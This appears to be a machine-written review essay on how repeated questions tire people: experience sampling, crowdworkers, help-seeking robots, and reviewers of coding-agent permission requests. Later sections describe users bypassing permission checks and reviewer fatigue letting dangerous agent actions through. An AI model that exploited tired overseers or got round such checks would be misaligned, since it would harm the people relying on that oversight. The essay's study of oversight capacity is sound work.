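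Pay may explain why frequent prompts seemed harmless. Eisele and colleagues paid students 40, 60 or 80 euros depending on how often the phone prompted them, but paid nothing extra for the longer questionnaire. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports an experiment with 313 students that kept pay equal. Each student received three questionnaires a day for one week and nine a day for another. One group started with three and the other with nine, and the researchers compared the groups during the first week. More frequent questionnaires increased the burden on students, but not the share of questionnaires they missed.

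Their second experiment, with 282 students, contradicted Eisele and colleagues on length as well. An 82-item questionnaire burdened students no more than a 33-item one, and they completed it about as often. The difference in pay can't easily explain this. It is therefore uncertain whether long questionnaires or frequent ones are harder on people in general.

The findings on frequency and compliance are more consistent. Hasselhorn and colleagues list five earlier experiments that varied how often people received questions, and none found an effect on compliance. Theirs was the sixth. (One analysis that combined many mental health studies did find lower compliance with more frequent questionnaires, but those studies also differed in other ways.)

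Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, reanalyzed the data from the same 163 students, using the time they spent on each screen to estimate how often they answered carelessly. According to a summary for the University of Oslo's *CREATE Seminar*, students who received more questionnaires a day gave more careless answers, and their carelessness increased faster from one day to the next, but the length of the questionnaires made no difference.

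Part of the conflict with the original analysis may come from the measures. Eisele and colleagues relied mainly on asking students whether they had paid attention, and a careless student may answer that question carelessly too. Time on screen is also an imperfect measure of carelessness, because practice makes people faster. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that answering time among 706 American adults fell by 32% within a week, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. Someone who gets nine prompts a day has more practice than someone who gets three, so skill and carelessness are hard to separate completely.

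Stone and colleagues also cite a study in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days. This is more worrying than a general increase in speed, because everyone needs some minimum time to read a question and answer it properly.

A few studies have lasted months. Hasselhorn and colleagues mention one in which depressed patients answered questions twice a day for five months, and their answers became less varied. The patients' moods may have become steadier, or the patients may have stopped noticing small differences. In another long study, people told interviewers they coped with the burden by answering quickly.

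Repeated questions can also change what an answer means. Stone and colleagues describe how an intense experience can change what a person counts as the top of a scale, so that they later give a lower score to something that hasn't changed. An annotator who has spent a month rating violent text might give a "3" to a reply that would have been a "4" in the first week. The lower score wouldn't come from tiredness or carelessness, and colleagues who had read the same material might agree with it.

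Most of these participants reported their own feelings, which they knew without investigating. Annotators and programmers have to examine something before they answer, so they may find the same number of questions harder to keep up with.

### Robots that fetch people from their offices

A robot in an office building may need help from people who, unlike participants in experience-sampling studies, haven't agreed to answer questions. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, consider robots that can't press a lift button or make coffee. They argue that if nobody is near the lift, the robot should plan to visit an office and bring someone back. It has to weigh the time spent waiting for a passer-by against the time needed to find a helper and the interruption to that person's work.

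One interruption may matter little, but interruptions add up if the robot keeps choosing the same people. Suppose a robot needs help with ten lift rides each working day. If it divides its requests equally among 20 willing people, each gets 20 requests in eight weeks. If it always goes to the two nearest people, each gets 200. The second plan saves the robot time at first, but those two people are probably the most likely to start closing their doors.

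A robot also has to infer why someone refused. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, by Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, presents a model that separates differences in how helpful people are from the circumstances of a request. Someone who is usually helpful may refuse because they are about to join a meeting. If the robot infers that they are unhelpful, it will send more requests to their neighbours, who may then become less willing to help.

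Nanavati and colleagues fitted their model to data from an online study. Its participants didn't have a robot at their door every day, so the data are weak evidence about who would stop helping after several months.

### Workers who stay accurate, and workers who leave

Some people answer a very large number of questions without getting noticeably worse at it. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Over three to nine months, workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The busiest 1% of those describing images each worked roughly 45 eight-hour days.

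These are the average results for people who completed at least 100 tasks of a given kind:

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers also became about 25% faster at checking, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, evidently without losing accuracy. A fall in response time over several weeks therefore doesn't show on its own that annotators have become careless.

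Workers can, however, save effort in some ways that don't lower their accuracy. Hata and colleagues counted an answer as correct if most of the other workers who checked it agreed, so a worker who wrote "the sky is blue" about every outdoor photograph could pass nearly every time. They therefore also measured the share of two-word sequences in each person's writing that were distinct. That share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. They estimated that about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions had come to rely on stock phrases that would suit almost any picture.

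The results also leave out most of the people who tried the work. Only 25% of those who described images completed 100 tasks, and only about 5% did so for the other two kinds of task. Hata and colleagues compared each worker's early answers with their later ones, so careless workers couldn't raise the average by leaving. But if workers quit as soon as they felt tired or bored, the researchers couldn't measure how those feelings would have affected their later answers.

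A further experiment shows how strongly people select themselves. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict standard (96% correct on hidden test questions) or a lenient one (70%), and only some could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. This suggests that workers with the lenient standard weren't doing only as much as they had to.

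The strict standard did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who completed tasks under it and could see their score, 200 stopped working once their score fell below 96%. Almost everyone with the lenient standard carried on even if their score fell below 70%, and many of them recovered. People apparently kept to their usual way of working and left if it didn't meet the standard.

The freedom to leave could make a large difference to long-run quality. Suppose 100 annotators are 95% accurate, and after two months 60 of them become so bored that their accuracy falls to 80%. If those 60 quit, the remaining answers are still 95% accurate, but if they have to stay, overall accuracy drops to 86%. Stable quality on Mechanical Turk is therefore more reassuring about people who choose to continue than about employees who have to review whatever an AI system sends them.

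### Turning the requests off

Programmers who are tired of permission requests can write a rule that allows certain commands, or turn the checks off entirely. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a command.

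Some of that growth is almost inevitable. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share of people with a rule can keep rising even if people don't write new ones more often. Heavy users also count more in the session figure than in the user figures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how these choices vary with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

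Anthropic thinks that experienced users let the agent work and intervene if something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. These users also interrupt more, which is a good argument against fatigue as the only explanation, since we wouldn't expect that from people who had simply stopped paying attention.

Interruptions are a weak sign of careful checking, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, people stepped in to supply missing information or corrections 32% of the time. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the person had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. People also interrupt more during complex tasks, which experienced users may attempt more often. And people who have turned off permission requests can't refuse an action beforehand, so they have to interrupt to stop it.

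The comparison by experience has the same problem as the records from Mechanical Turk. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, about 150 days before Anthropic published the results. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have wanted more automation from the beginning, and those who were disappointed by it may have given up long before. The rise from 20% to over 40% therefore doesn't necessarily mean individual users changed by that much.

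### Fatigue or justified trust?

People have good reasons to trust a coding agent more than they did a few months earlier. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. Anthropic also found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, though people were also using the agent for other kinds of work.

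Mistakes may also usually do little harm. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week would still take about eight irreversible ones, and a person who approves everything automatically wouldn't be asked before any of them.

There is also evidence that people tire of approval requests. Anthropic's engineers say that users escape this fatigue by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer or by turning off the requests. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, reported that fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Both accounts come from a company promoting an automated alternative, so they are better evidence that fatigue happens than of how common it is.

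Someone who trusts an agent to run a project's tests needs only a narrow rule allowing that command. But Anthropic reports that 5% had rules allowing any command, and another 43% had rules that in practice allow nearly everything, such as one permitting any Python program. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, people who write such broad rules seem to want to stop the questions more than to approve one kind of action, though some may not have realised how much they were allowing.

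Neither explanation accounts for the new users who approve everything from the start, because they haven't had time to tire of this agent's requests or learn how reliable it is.

Trust and fatigue probably both contribute. Trust would better explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together, while fatigue would better explain the very broad rules. Trust isn't justified just because nothing has gone wrong yet. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even when requests were still new to them.

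Records of individual users could help separate fatigue from trust. If people tend to turn off requests on days with unusually many of them, that would suggest fatigue. If they do so after a run of successful tasks, and turn the requests back on after a serious mistake, that would suggest trust.

People who turn off permission requests still get questions. In a sample of 500,000 turns, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to get approval only 11% of the time. Someone who approves actions automatically may therefore get fewer questions over the months, but a larger share of them will need real thought.

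### Strain among people who oversee AI at work

Employees often can't choose how much AI-assisted work they review. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. If a senior engineer reviews two changes a day from each of five colleagues, and AI tools double the colleagues' output, the engineer must do 20 reviews a day instead of 10 and may not have similar help with them.

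The article also cites an eight-month study of generative AI at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity came with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". Eight months is long enough for slow strain to appear, but the article doesn't give the number of employees or explain how the researchers measured burnout, so readers can't tell from it how common or severe the problem was.

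The article also doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, a study of a single company can't show that AI caused the strain, because a difficult deadline or a round of job cuts could have the same effect. Even if AI was the cause, the problem may have been the faster pace of work rather than the need to supervise the tools. Someone who takes on twice as many projects may become exhausted even if the AI never asks them anything.

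A company could test this by choosing at random which teams start using AI agents first, and measuring exhaustion in all the teams beforehand and every month afterwards. To separate the effect of supervision from that of workload, it could give two groups the same amount of work but have the agents ask one group for approval much more often. It would also need to follow up with people who resigned or moved to another team.

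## How many questions should a system ask?

The right number of questions depends on the system. It makes sense to keep asking as long as the value of the next answer outweighs the burden on the person and any harm to later answers. Researchers have turned this idea into workable rules, but most tests of the rules that allow for fatigue have used simulated people.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose a system asks a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, and the person answers wrongly at a rate e, whichever answer is correct. Information theory measures what the answer tells the system in bits:

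information = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Error rate | Information per answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% (guessing) | 0 bits |

As people make more errors, the information in their answers falls much faster than their accuracy. A person whose error rate rises from 10% to 30% still gets 70% of the questions right, but each answer carries less than a quarter as much information, so in theory it takes about 4.5 of them to match one earlier answer. In practice it can take more. A system that puts the same question to several people who are each wrong 30% of the time and takes the majority answer needs nine of them to get the error rate below 10%. Taking the majority wastes information because it treats a vote of five to four the same as a vote of nine to zero.

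Bits don't measure how much an answer matters. If a permission request is 99% likely to be harmless, even a perfect answer carries only about 0.08 bits, but it might save a company's database. A label for a puzzling photograph can carry a whole bit and make no noticeable difference to the finished model.

### When extra answers do harm

The formula never gives a negative number, so a tired person's answer still adds something if the system knows how unreliable it is. Extra answers can do harm if the system assumes the wrong error rate, if people tend to err in the same direction, or if a question uses up attention that a more important one needed.

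A system can mislabel a reply if it assumes the wrong error rate for its annotators. For example, a fresh annotator, who is wrong 5% of the time, calls a chatbot's reply safe. Later, two tired annotators, who are each wrong 30% of the time, call it harmful. If the reply was equally likely to be safe or harmful beforehand, the odds that it is safe are now 19 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. A system that assumes everyone is wrong 5% of the time would calculate the odds as 19 × 1/19 × 1/19, or 1 to 19, and conclude that the reply is almost certainly harmful. Its estimate would have been more accurate with only the first answer.

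Collecting more answers doesn't cancel out mistakes that lean in one direction. If tired annotators always choose the longer of two replies, a hundred of them will agree on the wrong one whenever the shorter reply is better.

### Why each kind of question needs its own error rate

A person may be good at comparing two robot movements and bad at demonstrating one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a robot ignores this. They describe a person's reliability with a number, β. If r is how much the person values an option, the chance that they choose A over B is

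P(A) = exp(β r_A) / [exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B)].

When β is 0, the person chooses at random. If A is better by one unit, they choose it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. If A is better by only a tenth of a unit, they choose it 57% of the time when β is 3. Unlike a fixed error rate, β therefore allows for more mistakes when the options are close in value.

Other kinds of answer are also choices. A demonstration is a series of choices between possible actions, and stopping a robot is a choice between possible moments to stop it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections, as choices.

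Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give each type its own formula. In their model, a rating shows which of several bands the person's opinion falls into, and the bands can differ in width. A person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes build up. To learn what the person wants, the system multiplies the probabilities from all the types together:

P(goal | answers) ∝ P(goal) × P(comparisons | goal) × P(ratings | goal) × P(demonstrations | goal) × P(stops | goal)

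With this method, nobody has to decide by hand how much weight to give a rating relative to a comparison. In tests, learning from several types of feedback together worked better than learning from one. But the feedback was simulated, so the tests don't show how well the formulas describe people.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person accidentally chooses an option that is worse by one unit. A system that assumes a β of 1 calculates that someone with the person's true goal would make this choice 27% of the time. If it assumes a β of 10, it gets 0.005%, so it practically rules out the person's true goal after a single slip. Underestimating β makes the system less confident than it could be, but a flawless person's answers will still fit their true goal at least as well as any other goal.

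To estimate β, the researchers asked people to answer as if they had a goal the robot already knew. They used 20 answers, five for each of four goals. If a person became tired during a session, an estimate made at the start would later be too high, so a system might have to repeat the test.

The best type of question also depends on β. The robot learned more from demonstrations when people were reliable and more from comparisons when they weren't, even if β was the same for both types. A system might therefore benefit from switching from demonstrations to comparisons as a person tires, though Ghosal and colleagues didn't test that. It should start with comparisons if the person is already bad at demonstrations.

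### Ask when the benefit exceeds the cost

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the person wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask first or do nothing. The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which for each option is

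p × (value if the person wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't).

These values are invented:

| | Person wants it | Person doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if p is below 38%, ask if p is between 38% and 78%, and act if p is above 78%. If the person is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth 0.1 less, whether or not they want the meeting. The program should then ask only if p is between 50% and 67%. If a question is worth another 0.1 less, asking is never the best option.

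The program should also ask more readily when a mistake could do more damage. If an unwanted action is worth −20 instead of 0, because it could delete someone's files, the program should ask unless it is about 99% sure that the person wants the action.

People could set the values or the two thresholds in LookOut. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on them before opening the calendar.

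This rule treats each question separately, so it leaves out what the program could learn from the answer and use later. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, added that benefit and tested the result on office workers. Their program, BusyBody, had to interrupt people to ask whether they were too busy to be interrupted. It used their answers to learn to predict this from their computer activity, their calendar and the sound of conversation.

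For two weeks, 37 people each used one of four versions of the system. One asked at random times. Another asked whenever it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that the person was busy. A third asked when the expected improvement in its predictions was worth more than the interruption. The fourth used the same rule but could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted, such as those from a different workplace, and bring them back later.

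| When it asked | Questions per day | Person was busy | Correct predictions after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When uncertain | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When worth the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| When worth the cost, with old answers set aside | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The last version asked an average of 36 questions in two weeks, nearly all of them in the first week, and predicted about as well as the versions that asked several times as many. Asking when uncertain reduced the number of questions only slightly and didn't improve the predictions, which is a reason for caution about using uncertainty alone to decide when to ask.

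The groups had only nine or ten people each, and the difference in annoyance between the last version and the others was barely significant (p = 0.049). Every version also asked about two random test questions an hour, so people had more interruptions than the table shows. For people who got random questions, BusyBody's predictions were right only 66% of the time. Those people were busy 73% of the time, so a program that always guessed "busy" would probably have done better.

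Kapoor and Horvitz also had to set a price for each interruption, and chose one dollar if the person was free and two if they were busy. They used similar amounts for wrong predictions. With a lower price for interruptions, the program would have asked more often. A designer can't use the rule to decide how many questions to ask until someone has estimated what a question costs, and that estimate may be wrong by a large factor.

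In a survey after the study, 22 of 36 respondents thought training such a system would be worth the effort, but 24 wanted the questions to stop after a few days of training. They seem to have accepted frequent questions for a short time more readily than occasional questions indefinitely, although half of those with the least demanding version were willing to let the questions continue.

### Choosing between kinds of question

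A system that can ask several types of question has to choose which type to ask and when to ask it. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova had a simulated robot learn to recognise a main dish, a snack, a fruit and a drink. The robot could ask for an example of one of these, what a particular object was, or which features mattered, such as colour or size. It could ask about features only once.

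Before each question, the robot scored its current state of knowledge:

U = w₁ × (how well it tells objects apart) + w₂ × (how balanced its examples are)

The first part of the robot's score was the gap between the probabilities it gave to the most likely and least likely examples of each category. The second was the number of examples in its smallest category divided by the number in its largest. The robot simulated the possible answers to every question it could ask and calculated the average score it would have after each question. It asked the question with the highest average score if that was higher than its current score, and otherwise stayed silent.

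Bullard and colleagues compared this method with fixed orders, such as asking about features first and then about individual objects. In the easier task, packing a lunchbox, all these methods levelled off after about 20 questions. A robot that asked only for examples, or only for labels, needed about 40. A robot that chose question types at random often improved suddenly once it happened to ask about features, so it is probably best to ask about features early.

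Choosing when to ask helped in a harder task, where food changed as someone prepared lunch and an apple might go from whole to sliced. Each robot could ask 60 questions. When the scene changed slowly, the robot that could stay silent spread its questions over 374 steps, mostly asking soon after something had changed. It learned significantly more than the other robots, which used up their questions in the first 60 steps, often on objects that looked the same as before.

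One of the researchers answered all the questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would have coped. The score also leaves out the person's effort. In the slow version of the harder task, 52% of the successful robot's questions were requests for an example, compared with about 13% for the fixed orders. If examples took as long as the demonstrations people gave the robot Simon (24 seconds, compared with three for a label), its 60 questions would take about 14 minutes to answer, compared with about six minutes for the fixed orders. Counting questions would hide that difference. A simple improvement would be to divide the expected gain from each question by the time it takes to answer.

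### Sending fewer requests to a reviewer

The burden of a permission request is harder to estimate, because each one uses some of the attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous request later. In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 100 requests a day, two of them dangerous. An automated filter sends the 20 most suspicious to a person, including on average 1.6 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is fresh and catches 80% of the dangerous requests they see, so they stop 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 a day. If the agent sends all 100 and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, they stop only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 a day.

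Sending everything would be better if the reviewer still caught more than 64% of the dangerous requests. The filter also has to find more than half of the dangerous requests to beat sending everything. If it picked 20 requests at random, they would include only 0.4 dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would stop 0.32. Even the good filter lets the agent run 80 requests without a check, and a dangerous one gets through every two or three days.

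The example assumes that a fresh reviewer is good at spotting danger. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 requests. At those rates, a person who sees only the 20 suspicious requests would stop 0.27 dangerous ones a day, and a person who sees all 100 would stop about 0.22. Showing people fewer requests can't help much if they rarely recognise a dangerous one.

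Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored the same trade-off with a simulated reviewer. After n requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before getting tired. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 never misses anything in the first 25 requests. By the 50th they catch half of the dangerous ones, and from the 65th onwards they catch a fifth.

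The test used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing software or deleting a folder. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Turan then varied how high an action's score had to be before the reviewer saw it:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
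|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer saw too few actions, the filter let dangerous ones through. When they saw too many, they became tired and approved them.

The best shares of 64% to 72% are a poor guide to real use, because Turan chose difficult cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. If only two in 100 were dangerous, a good filter could probably send far fewer. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows directly from this.

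It is also uncertain which actions were really dangerous, because a single person labeled them. Turan had a language model judge the same actions as three different reviewers, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did.

Sending fewer requests is better only if attention falls steeply enough as requests increase. In the invented example, a reviewer whose catch rate fell only from 80% to 70% would stop 1.4 dangerous requests a day by seeing everything, compared with 1.28 with the filter. The English specialists who read 200 mammograms in a row showed no clear fall in the cancers they found, so they may be closer to that case. To set a limit for a particular job, a company would have to measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes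 with the number of requests.

### Adjusting to the person during a session

Turan's filter uses the same threshold all day. A system could also send a person fewer cases as they get tired. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in FALCON, which divides cases between a classifier and a human expert.

For each case, FALCON uses the image and the number of cases the expert has already handled to choose whether the classifier or the expert decides. Each case sent to the expert adds one to that number, so getting a better answer now may make a later one worse. In training, the system receives a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the share of cases it sends to the expert falls outside a set range, such as 55% to 65%.

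The simulated experts first warmed up and then declined along an S-shaped curve. In a test with everyday photographs, they started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and eventually fell to between 40% and 50%. To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI, and combined the results into a score out of 100:

| Images | FALCON | Best method that ignores fatigue |
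|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Slides of colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs labelled by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Microscope images of mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

With the everyday photographs, FALCON's lead was 4 to 5 points when experts tired at a normal or rapid rate, and about 2.5 points when they hardly tired. Some of its advantage therefore probably comes from something other than tracking fatigue. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover until the next session, so it can't show whether a short break would work as well as sending fewer cases.

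FALCON needs a rough idea of how people tire. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, avoid assuming a particular curve. Their system learns from the order of cases in past sessions and from whether the expert's recent answers were right. In theory, it should pass on a case when

P(expert is right at this moment) ≥ P(classifier's best guess is right).

Under the rule, tracking a person's condition helps only if the person is sometimes more accurate than the classifier and sometimes less. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure about an image. If the expert's accuracy falls from 95% in the morning to 85% in the afternoon, the system should pass the image on only in the morning. If it falls from 99% to 93%, the system should pass the image on at either time, so knowing that the expert is tired doesn't change the decision.

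Mou and colleagues compared their system with a standard method that ignores time, using three simulations:

| Task | How the simulated expert changed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in small photographs | Like one of three real annotators | 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points |
| Finding problems in chest X-rays | Like radiologists over a working week, but more strongly | From 0.79 to 0.84 and from 0.77 to 0.81 (1 is perfect) |
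| Recognising hate speech in tweets | Along one of three invented curves | 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points |

They also replayed the three annotators' real answers, 200 from each. The improvements were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to those in the simulation, though the smallest could easily be due to chance. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real people make more mistakes on difficult images.

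But the researchers chose three unusual annotators. Of the 2,571 people who had labelled the photographs, they were among only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their session. With most annotators, such a system would have much smaller changes in accuracy to act on. The radiologists' pattern was based on how closely trainees' reports matched the final versions, which isn't a direct measure of accuracy. Mou and colleagues also exaggerated the changes because the original ones were too small to affect which cases the system should pass on.

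The system mostly relied on the pattern it had learned in training, and it lost at most 0.36 percentage points when it wasn't told whether the annotators' answers were right. In these tests, each annotator got worse in the way the system had already learned. Information about recent answers helped more when the simulated annotators departed from their usual pattern. A real system would need records of earlier sessions, and it would do worse if people tired differently from day to day.

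That information is often unavailable for permission requests, because nobody may find out whether a refused command would have done harm. A system that stops sending cases to a tired person also can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records to monitor workers.

### How many machines can one person serve?

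When several machines share one supervisor, each has to ask less often, or the supervisor has to answer faster. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can serve the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work well without help, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it each time. If a coding agent works for nine minutes between questions and each question takes a minute to answer, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can serve, is ten. If the person also needs half a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to seven.

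These numbers are upper limits, because they assume the person never rests and no two machines need help at once. If many machines ask at random times, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as u/(1 − u) times the average length of an answer, where u is the share of time the person is busy. On average, a machine waits for the length of one answer if the person is busy half the time, four answers at 80%, and nine at 90%.

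Driverless taxis are an example of a very high fan-out. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. If every car were on the road, the average car could use a helper for at most 2.3% of its driving time, or 1.4 minutes per hour. If only half the cars were on the road, the limit would be 2.8 minutes per hour. The actual amount is probably lower, because some helpers have to be free for cars that can't wait long, such as one blocking traffic. Sharing a pool of 70 helpers keeps waits shorter than assigning each helper their own 43 cars.

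Fan-out can also rise because people have become careless. If the person with ten coding agents starts skimming and spends 15 seconds on each question instead of a minute, their fan-out under the formula rises to 37. To use the formula safely, a company should enter the time that a careful answer takes, even if its staff usually spend less.

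## Which designs reduce the burden?

Most designs that cut the number of questions or make them easier to answer also cause a new problem. If a system delays its questions, it may have to stop work until someone answers. If software makes the routine decisions, people get less practice making them. Automated review has the largest measured effect on dangerous actions, but nearly all the figures come from companies that sell it. The evidence for the other designs comes mostly from studies of phone users, volunteers labelling tweets and simulated people.

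### Better moments and batches

A system can hold a question until the person finishes a task, or save several and ask them together. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested batching in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). They had 237 smartphone owners in India install an app that controlled when notifications appeared. After a normal week, the app delivered each person's notifications for two weeks in one of four randomly chosen ways: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or never. People could still open any app to check for messages. Each evening they rated their day from 1 to 7:

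| | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

People who got their notifications in three batches a day concentrated better and felt less stressed than people with normal delivery, though they worried more about missing something. The results also show that they felt more productive, although the abstract says at one point that they felt less productive. The only clear benefit of hourly batches was that people felt less interrupted. Neither kind of batching clearly raised anxiety, but getting no notifications at all did.

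The experiment measured nearly 30 outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Participants judged their own productivity. About 31% of participants answered too few surveys to be included in the analysis, though the share was similar in all the groups.

Fitz and colleagues also describe a 2004 laboratory experiment on the timing of single interruptions. People doing tasks such as editing text felt more time pressure and frustration when notifications arrived at random than when nothing interrupted them. Notifications that came only between tasks didn't have this effect.

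An AI agent may have to stop working until someone answers its question, whereas most phone notifications don't require a decision and can be ignored for six hours without holding anything up. Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes after each answer before it needs another. If its supervisor answers once an hour, the agent works a third of the time. If its supervisor answers only at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, it works one hour a day.

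There is little direct evidence of how such waiting affects people's work. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted its automated reviewer, the people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Those people may already have been more productive, and the number of changes does not measure their quality.

Batching therefore suits questions that don't hold up the work, but even then it has drawbacks. In McFarlane's video game, saving up interruptions worked badly because the game continued while players dealt with the backlog. People in the smart-glasses study also had to work harder to remember what a late question was about.

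*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a version that may avoid the memory problem. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together, so the person can judge related actions side by side. This is safe only if the person can still undo the changes.

### Grouping questions and starting with easy ones

Grouping questions by type should save time, because people slow down after each change of type, though this is untested for questions from an AI system. But grouping also makes people more likely to misread the next type of question, since survey respondents answered less consistently after a run of similar statements. A clear break between groups might reduce this risk.

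Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, studied difficulty instead of type. Their idea is that annotators can learn a task while doing it if the easy items come first. In principle, the best order is the one with the lowest total time,

T = Σ t(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where t is the time that item xᵢ takes someone who has already labelled the items before it. Nobody can find this order by trying them all, because even 60 items have about 8 × 10⁸¹ possible orders. Lee and colleagues therefore sorted items by estimated difficulty. Some of their estimates needed only the text, such as the length of the sentences or a standard readability formula. Others came from a model that learned from how long the annotator had taken so far.

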